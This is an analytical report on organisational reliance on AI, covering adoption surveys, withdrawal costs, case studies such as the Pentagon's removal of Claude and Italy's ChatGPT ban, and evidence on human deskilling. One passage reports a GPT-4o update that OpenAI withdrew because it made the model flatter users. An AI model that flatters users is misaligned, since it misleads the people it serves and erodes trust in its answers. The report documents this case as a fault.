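Executives report more AI use than anyone else. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Senior executives may know more about their company than the people who fill in government surveys. But Bick and colleagues note that the executives were asked about their personal use before their firm's, which may have led them to confuse the two. They also note that the American sample seems to contain too many large firms. Allen adds that executives may feel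 some pressure to report AI use.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | One person per firm | Any business function in the past two weeks | 25% of firms (November 2026) |
| EU firm survey | A manager responsible for IT, at firms with 10 or more employees | Any of eight listed technologies | 20% of firms (early 2025) |
| Atlanta Fed | Senior executives | Any AI use by the firm | Firms employing 78% of workers (November 2025) |
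| Harvard tracker | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 40.5% of workers (August 2026) |
| Gallup | Employees | AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% of employees (August 2026) |

Payment records avoid some of the problems of self-reporting. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses data from Ramp, a financial technology company. The data cover only Ramp's customers, who may be keener on new software than most firms. They also miss the use of free chatbots and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

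Every method misses some hidden use. Employees may use AI without telling their employer, and Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function. Others don't notice the AI built into their search engine or office program. Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower limit for this reason, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) gives spell checkers and autocomplete as examples. Hidden use is probably light in most cases, but it is still a concern for safety because a manager who doesn't know that a process uses AI will not prepare for the AI to fail.

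Hours of use are more informative about the correction window than any of the headline figures, and the Census data on business functions help show where those hours might matter most.

### The dip of late 2025

In November 2025 AI adoption appeared to be falling. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* estimated from Census data that the employment-weighted share of workers using AI had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. The decline was sharpest at firms with more than 250 employees, where the rate dropped from around 14% in July to 12% by the end of the summer.

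Other measures also suggested that use had stalled or fallen. Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that 37% of Americans used generative AI at work in September 2025, down from 46% in June. In the survey behind the Harvard tracker, daily use at work rose only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025. Ramp's measure had levelled off after a surge.

Growth in AI use probably slowed in the middle of 2025, since several independent sources agree. It is much less clear that firms were giving AI up. The Census figure for all firms was still near its highest level, and the fall among large firms was based on few responses. About 440 large firms reply to each survey, so a single survey's estimate has a margin of error of around three points. Averaging several surveys reduces that error, but the fall of two points is still small.

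The result for daily use depends heavily on the months compared. Using the same survey, Allen found that daily use grew by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025, from 9% to 12% of workers. He also found that use at work grew faster in the last quarter of that year than in any earlier quarter of the series.

The Census Bureau broadened its question that month, so nobody can tell whether large firms' use of AI in production recovered. Under the new question, their overall use rose from around 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, according to Willison. The fall therefore wasn't the start of a lasting decline. The Economist itself had pointed out that the spread of home computers slowed in the late 1980s before speeding up in the 1990s.

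Even a real fall in headline uptake would be weak evidence that reliance had fallen. If ten firms drop a chatbot they barely used and one insurer hands its claims process to AI, uptake falls while reliance may rise. Firms that can stop using AI within a few weeks without visible harm to their business are not dependent on it.

### The heaviest users

A small group of workers gets most of the benefit from AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). They found that 55% of workers used AI less than once a month or not at all. The 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If AI disappeared, the typical worker would lose nothing directly, but one in eleven would need at least an extra working day each week. The time savings are workers' own estimates, which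 may be unreliable, since programmers in the METR trial misjudged whether AI was making them faster or slower.

Heavy AI use is concentrated in a few industries. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and 8 to 17% in the other seven industries. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI.

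Use also varies widely between people with the same job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that in 80% of occupations at least one worker in five uses generative AI, but in most of them fewer than half do. They call this pattern "widespread but shallow". It is fairly reassuring for now, because a heavy user often has a colleague who does similar work without AI.

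AI companies' own staff are among the deepest users of AI. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

Suppose that all of Anthropic's engineers use Claude and spend half of their time on code. With an m of 0.9 for coding, R is 1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, about 35 times the estimate for the American workforce. This is probably too high, because a model can write most of the lines while people make most of the difficult decisions. Anthropic's own estimate of delegation is lower. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human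 supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the level is uncertain, but such a large increase in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone.

Anthropic is an atypical employer because its staff build the tool, know its weaknesses and do work at which AI is unusually good. Their experience still shows that a skilled profession can go from writing its own work to checking a model's within a few years, at least where results are easy to test. A hospital or a court could take much longer, but the national average would be a poor guide to how far any particular one had gone.

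The chat logs that AI companies hold can only partly show who else delegates this much. They record what people ask a model to do and how much of the task they hand over, but Bick and colleagues found that studies based on such logs tend to sort chats into generic activities that many occupations share, which makes it hard to connect the chats to particular jobs. Measuring what share of a worker's week AI takes up also requires asking the worker, because logs only describe conversations.

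### How a small share can stop a whole organisation

Averages can also make reliance look too small. Suppose an insurer has 200 employees, five of whom assess every incoming claim. If those five spend 90% of their time using AI, and AI mainly does 90% of that work, R for the company is 0.025 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 2%. That is close to the estimate for the whole American workforce, but if the AI fails, the insurer can't pay any claims. The other 195 may be unable to help, even if they rarely use AI themselves.

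This is a serious objection to using R alone, because work passes between functions and a stoppage in one can halt the rest. The solution is to calculate R separately for each function and measure how much of the organisation's output has to pass through it. For the insurer, R is 81% in claims and zero elsewhere, but every payment depends on claims. A firm that uses AI in only one function may therefore be more exposed than one that uses it lightly in ten.

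The Census results suggest that few American firms had reached this position by early 2026. Adopters used AI least in distribution, production and sourcing, where a stoppage would quickly affect customers. Most firms can manage for a week without AI help on marketing copy. IT is more worrying, because 41% of adopters use AI there and nearly every other function needs working computers. However, the survey doesn't show whether those firms use it to draft help pages or to run their networks.

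For the same reason, the Census Bureau's old question was more useful than its critics allowed. It asked only about AI used in producing goods and services, so it missed a lot of AI use, but it came closer than the broader question to identifying firms whose main business would suffer without AI.

Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report falling employment. After accounting for those factors, they found no significant link between individual workers' use of AI for their tasks and job cuts. These results are correlations, and only 2% of firms reported any AI-related fall in employment. Still, the pattern suggests that a firm is more likely to lose the people who could take over the work from AI when managers build AI into a function than when employees choose to use a chatbot.

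## Dependence: what it costs to take AI away

How much people depend on an AI system is determined more by how hard it would be to replace than by how often they use it. A programmer who works with an AI tool all day hardly depends on it if she could switch to an equally good rival in an afternoon, while a hospital that uses an AI system only twice a week may depend on it heavily if none of its doctors can read the scans the system handles.

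The withdrawal cost is therefore a better test of dependence than the amount of use. It depends on how much warning users get as well as on the technology:

W = S + d × (T − N)

W is the withdrawal cost, and S is the one-off cost of installing a replacement and learning to use it. T is the number of days this takes, N is the number of days' notice, and d is the daily loss while users have neither system. If N is greater than T, the second term is zero. A worse replacement adds a lasting loss.

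Suppose an insurer loses $50,000 a day when its claims system is down, and needs 60 days and $400,000 to install a replacement. If the system disappears overnight, W is $3.4 million. With 60 days' notice, W is $400,000. A fault that can wait two months is therefore much cheaper to act on than one that requires an immediate shutdown, even if the insurer uses the system just as much in both cases.

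### A model, a supplier or the capability itself

A company may depend on one particular model because it has tuned its instructions and checks to how that model behaves. It can then fall back on another model, perhaps from the same developer. If its contracts, security approvals and software connections all run through one supplier, it depends on that supplier and can fall back on a rival. It may also depend on the capability itself, such as writing software or sorting intelligence reports. If it has to give up that capability, switching suppliers won't help, and it can only fall back on people or older tools.

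Losing a capability should disrupt a user at least as much as losing its supplier, and losing the supplier at least as much as losing one of its models. Which loss matters depends on the fault. A bug in one model means withdrawing that model. If a developer's safeguards fail across all its products, customers may have to leave the developer. If every language model shared a weakness, customers would have no unaffected language model to switch to.

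### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Most users probably lost very little, because they had a newer model in the same app at no extra cost. But some had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth and protested loudly. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week.

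OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, and this time did not bring it back. It had given two weeks' notice in January, when it wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If the same share applied to 700 million weekly users, that would be 700,000 people. The percentage understates how many people wanted the model, because only paying customers could select it. Some of them protested again before OpenAI went ahead.

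Hours of use and lost output don't measure this kind of attachment. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, found emotional attachment mixed with practical reliance. People who post about an outage are likely to be unusually attached, so the paper can't show how common such attachment is. The GPT-4o case suggests that it doesn't need to be common to lead a company to reverse a decision, at least for a while.

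Dependence can also get in the way of a correction, because users will resist the removal of a fault they like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter its users. The warmth that people missed in August was probably related to that fault.

### The Pentagon leaves Anthropic

The Pentagon took much longer to remove Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude had been part of the Maven Smart System since 2024, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Futurism's *Killer Claude*. Maven is Palantir software that sorts intelligence and suggests and ranks targets.

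The Pentagon signed up Google, OpenAI and xAI alongside Anthropic in July 2025, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). But in February 2026 the military did not yet use the other three companies' models for its more sensitive classified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). A senior official also told Axios that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government uses. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for the Pentagon, so spending would have been a poor guide to how much it depended on Anthropic.

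Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because Claude was already embedded in military platforms. Officials evidently expected an immediate withdrawal to be too disruptive. The military was using Claude to select targets in Iran within hours of the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Futurism cites.

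On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If he was right, the Pentagon began replacing them at least seven weeks after the order.

Scientific American explained some of the delay. Engineers had to remove each connection to Claude separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. One expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Operators who had learned where Claude tended to make mistakes had to learn where a different model makes them.

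Other delays had little to do with engineering. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some military users were stalling and others were preparing to go back to Claude, because they expected the dispute to end. An IT contractor said staff had only just got operators comfortable with AI. Private firms, which probably needed fewer approvals, moved sooner. Capital Brief reported that defence technology companies were dropping Claude soon after the order.

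In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, does not report what the 90% measured, so the remaining 10% may have included the work that was hardest to move.

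The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to a BBC report that 정 (2026) cites in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The removal took just over seven months and finished about five weeks late. 정 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, but Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that nobody had explained the delay.

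Accounts conflict on when the military stopped using Claude in Maven. On 17 March Stanley said that replacing it in the Iran operations would not begin for a month. Three days later a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Corps would not be using Claude in Maven. In September Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the June report of continuing tests makes a very early date unlikely for the military as a whole. The statements are consistent if the Marines stopped first and other users followed between late April and July, although no public document seems to confirm this. The date matters because a sudden loss of Claude would probably have done the most harm in Maven. If the Maven work had moved by July, the Pentagon replaced Claude in its most critical use in about five months or less, and spent the last weeks replacing it in less urgent ones.

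It is also unclear how much the Pentagon lost. Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. The contractor who spoke to Air Force Times called Claude the best and Grok inconsistent. Michael had reason to praise the change and the contractor had reason to resent it, and the models improved between March and September. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, and not the replacement models, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the removal did.

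The Pentagon ended its dependence on Anthropic, but its use of AI grew during the removal, and it probably now depends on AI more than before. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, which had previously relied on Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). This gave 3 million military and civilian staff access to them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). One official now refuses to look at work that staff have not run through AI at least once.

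Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", whoever supplied it. The rival contracts of 2025 had not prevented that reliance, because a model that has not passed security review can't take over classified work at short notice. A fallback has to be installed and approved in advance.

Fear of dependence also influenced the legal case. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Customers who share that worry may prefer open-weight models, even though faults in those are harder to correct.

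### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in the country until 28 April. The ban affected everyone in Italy at once, for reasons unrelated to their work, so economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to measure the effect of Italy's ban. They used a difference-in-differences method, subtracting the change in Austria and France, which had no ban, from the change in Italy. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally.

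The paper reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. That figure covers only the chance that a developer published a software release on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%, among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Those users' total activity and broader counts of their code contributions did not fall significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

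The recovery seems partly due to workarounds. On the first working day of the ban, the share of Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make users appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers lost output because they spent time getting around the ban. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the search and Tor data cover all internet users, not just programmers.

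The 50% figure is a poor summary of the ban's effect, because the paper's replacement weakens that result considerably. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on either side of the ban. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that users became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

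*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found a moderate loss. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban until four weeks after it, and measured productivity by counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users it fell by 15.2%, and four weeks after access returned it was still about 8% below its earlier level, though that 8% estimate is only weakly significant. More experienced users had no significant fall.

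The studies disagree about beginners, and the different lengths of the ban they cover don't fully explain why. When Bonabi and colleagues looked only at the first week, their main results hardly changed. The studies also measure activity differently. Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people did, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone did anything on a given day. A beginner who was active on more days but wrote less code would therefore look less productive in the first study and more productive in the second. The two teams also define beginners differently, one as the newest quarter of users and the other as roughly the newer half.

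Both studies cover only public projects, many of them run by volunteers. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) describes another study that used Italian companies' share prices. Share prices can capture losses outside programming, but they measure what investors expected rather than what firms lost.

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it, so few people had had time to forget how they worked without it. The ban removed only ChatGPT and lasted four weeks. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid AI tool that completes code, though Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that many switched to it.

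### Driverless cars on freeways

California withdrew an AI capability from one setting when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. It acted after several of the cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, according to Fortune's November 2026 article on the company's crash record. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

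Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only about a year. Its customers could take a slower route through the city, drive themselves or book a car with a human driver, so the main loss was probably time. They may also be less safe. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but most of the miles it studied were probably on city streets, so the result may not hold for freeways. If it does, sending passengers back to human drivers will injure some people, and those injuries are part of the harm of withdrawing the service.

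Human drivers still far outnumber Waymo's cars, so California could take them off the road within days. A city whose taxi and bus services had shrunk would find that decision much harder.

### Hours without a chatbot

Outages take AI away from everyone at once, without anyone deciding to. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, cut off ChatGPT, Claude and many other services. By Cloudflare's account, the main disruption lasted about three hours and full recovery took just under six. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* that news coverage of the outage described how much workers had come to rely on these tools every day.

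The Cloudflare failure exposed a weakness in using a rival supplier as a fallback. A company that pays for both ChatGPT and Claude is protected if either OpenAI or Anthropic has trouble, but not if infrastructure they both use fails. The company needs to check what infrastructure the two suppliers share before counting the second as a fallback.

Complaints are a poor measure of how much people lose when an AI tool goes down, because most users don't report a short outage and those who do may have lost very little. Users filed about 68,000 reports of problems with ChatGPT on 2 December 2025, according to data from the outage-tracking website Downdetector cited in ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so that is fewer than one report for every 10,000 of them.

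Reports about Claude rose from almost none in early 2025 to nearly 315,000 in the first quarter of 2026, as its use for programming grew quickly. Some of that rise reflects a less stable service, some reflects more users, and some may reflect users who could no longer easily do without it, but we can't tell from the total how much each contributed.

### Comparing the removals

| Removal | Time in use | Time to remove | Substitute | Loss |
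|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 15 months at the first attempt | Immediate, then reversed; final six months later | Newer models in the same app | Small for most, strong for a few |
| Claude from the Pentagon | About two years | Just over seven months | ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok | No public measure; users disagree |
| ChatGPT from Italy | Four months | Immediate; back after four weeks | Copilot, VPNs, working unaided | From no clear effect to 6% of programmers' output |
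| Waymo from freeways | About a year | Immediate or within days | City routes and human drivers | Mostly time, possibly some safety |
| Cloudflare outage | Three years for ChatGPT | Immediate; back within six hours | Waiting | Unmeasured, mostly delay |

How long an AI model has been in use is a poor predictor of how long it takes to remove. GPT-4o had been available for over a year, and OpenAI could replace it in a day. Claude had been in Maven for only slightly longer, but the Pentagon had connected it to classified systems and had no approved alternative. In all these cases, having a working substitute matters more than the age of the technology.

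One objection is that short outages make people look less dependent than they are, because they wait for access to return. A diary study supports this. Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent AI users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without language models for four working days and record each time they wanted one. Some postponed tasks until the study ended, some gave tasks up, and others accepted lower-quality writing. One rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Counting only the work finished in those four days would have missed much of this, because the postponed work would be done later and the drop in quality might never appear in the figures.

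One participant said that she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due that week. METR (2026), the organisation behind the trial in which AI slowed programmers down, found that significantly more developers declined to join its later study than its earlier trial because they did not want to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some. The people who would lose the most by giving up AI are the least likely to volunteer, so studies of volunteers will tend to underestimate dependence. The Italian ban avoids this bias because nobody could openly opt out, although some people got around it with a VPN.

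Forced exits may instead make leaving look harder than it is. A customer who must leave by a fixed date spends extra to move quickly, while one who leaves when a contract ends can fit the change into other work. The Pentagon faced a deadline, and resistance from users who hoped to keep Claude took up part of its seven months. A willing organisation with simpler approvals could probably have finished sooner.

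However, the exit was less rushed than this objection implies. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements, so N in the formula was close to T and few users had to go without an AI model. The Pentagon also had powerful political backing, ample money and three strong rival suppliers competing for the work. An ordinary hospital or city government might take longer, even with willing staff. Seven months is a reasonable figure for a large, security-conscious organisation replacing one supplier in a competitive market, but other organisations could take more or less time.

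A more serious problem is that, except in outages, somebody had to judge each withdrawal bearable before it happened. OpenAI reversed its decision when it turned out to have misjudged. Systems that nobody would dare to remove are missing from the evidence. Completed withdrawals therefore come disproportionately from places where dependence was low or substitutes were good, and they probably cause less disruption than the withdrawals nobody attempts would.

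None of these removals took a general capability, such as writing software, away from people who had used it for years. The closest evidence is self-reports from a few heavy users. All ten participants in the diary study said language models had held back their skills, and a junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Ten people's opinions can't show how common this is, but they suggest a ban on ChatGPT today would hurt programmers more than Italy's did in 2023.

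## Losing the human fallback

The simplest fallback for an AI system is somebody who can do the same work without it. Italian programmers still had that fallback in 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old. It can disappear if experienced workers lose skills because AI has taken over the tasks they used to practise, if newcomers who learn with AI never acquire those skills, or if organisations stop hiring and training people to do the work. Experienced workers can start to lose skills within months, but they can probably regain them with practice. An organisation that stops training people may not notice the loss for ten years, and could need another ten to rebuild the expertise.

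### Experienced workers get rusty

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of the doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Once they had the AI, the centres used it on only some days. The comparison covers only examinations without AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after.

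The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse decisions without the algorithm than if one had never used it. Budzyń and colleagues could only compare the doctors with their own earlier performance, and a lot else changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795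 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the decline. The study adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Two other figures in the study also cast doubt on such a loss. The number of unaided examinations fell by less than a fifth in the second period, so the doctors were still practising without AI. When they used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Earlier trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, which should have more than offset the six-point fall in unaided detection.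 Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors looked less carefully with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 doctors in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. However, some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and an analysis that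 allowed for differences between individual doctors found almost no change from the first phase to the last. For the experienced doctors, the result rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, though not a smaller one.

The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. Doctors may look less carefully when they have recently had AI help.

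Experiments show that effort can fall after only minutes of AI use. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 people. Some participants could use GPT-5 for 10 to 15 minutes while solving fractions or answering reading questions, then lost it without warning. In the better designed of the two fraction trials, they went on to solve 71% of the test problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had AI. In the reading trial, they solved 76%, compared with 89%. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so they had probably become less willing to try. In two of the three trials, they also skipped significantly more problems. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and Liu and colleagues tested them only immediately afterwards, so the effect might be weaker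 at work or gone by the next day.

Skills do fade over longer periods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Airline pilots seem to keep physical skills much better than mental ones. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites research in which 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilots, although their physical flying skills had lasted well. This is a bad sign for office work, where AI mostly replaces mental skills.

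### Newcomers do not learn

A newcomer who has always worked with AI may never have learned the skills that a rusty expert could recover. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

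The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper reports it as 17%. They were not significantly faster at the tasks either. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught them how the library worked.

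How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four who had it write all the code scored 39% on average, while the seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%. Two who generated code and then questioned the assistant about it scored 86%. These groups are tiny. The participants also chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment on a different task, found a similar pattern. People with heavy AI help did well even if they paid little attention, but those who had stayed engaged did much better after they lost the AI.

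Most of Shen and Tamkin's participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so they were experienced programmers learning a new library. The experiment lasted about an hour, while learning a profession takes years. Evidence from schools covers slightly longer periods. In a trial that Park and colleagues cite, students who practised maths with GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower on exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided at least part of the harm.

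Some evidence points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later independent work than doctors with conventional training. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Still, AI that points at a growth may teach a trainee where to look, whereas AI that writes a whole program leaves the trainee much less to do.

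Employers may not notice that a newcomer isn't learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that people's results with AI overstated how well they later did alone. Those who never asked for AI did better later than their practice results suggested. A manager who sees only finished work could easily promote the wrong person.

### Organisations stop hiring and training

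Suppose a firm stops training people to do a job without AI. If 5% of the staff who can still do it leave each year, half will be left after about 13 years. If 15% leave each year, half will be left after about four. Most people who leave take their skills to another employer, so the profession shrinks more slowly. If every firm stopped training at once, careers lasted 40 years, and workers were spread evenly across all ages, half of the experts would have retired after 20 years.

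Whether firms have a reason to stop training juniors depends on whom AI helps most. Earlier studies that Shen and Tamkin review mostly found the largest gains among less experienced workers, which makes juniors better value to employ. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* cites newer data on more than 160,000 software developers, which showed gains mainly among experienced ones. If that pattern spreads, a firm can increase its output by giving AI to its senior staff and hiring fewer juniors. It can also hope to recruit future senior staff from rivals, but that works only as long as the rivals keep training juniors.

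*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models how a firm decides whether to let juniors do work by hand when its workers can leave. Manual work lowers output today, because the AI is faster or more accurate, but it builds a skill that the firm may need when the AI fails. As AI improves, that skill becomes harder to maintain. But workers value jobs in which they learn, so a firm competing for staff may have to offer practice to attract them. The model is theoretical and doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

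Total employment is a poor guide to whether firms have stopped taking trainees, because a firm that does so but keeps everyone else shrinks only slowly. So the lack of a large drop in American payrolls is little reassurance. The number of beginners hired in each occupation would show the change much sooner, especially alongside a measure of how many of them learn to work unaided.

### The enrichment paradox

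Park and colleagues combine forgetting and delegation in a model with two equations. H is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first equation gives the change in skill over time. People learn at a rate set by α, but only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn faster if they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach full skill. The small number ε allows somebody with no skill to start learning again. People forget at a rate set by β, in proportion to how much they delegate.

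In the second equation, K is the AI's ability compared with a human expert's. People delegate more when K is higher than H, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy each other, so each person's delegation grows with the population average, D̄, at a rate set by δ.

These equations have two stable outcomes when K is below 1. People either keep their full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose the skill. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.8 while K was below 0.8, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where a small improvement in AI causes the largest loss of skill. They call this effect the enrichment paradox, after an ecological model in which a richer food supply destabilizes an animal population.

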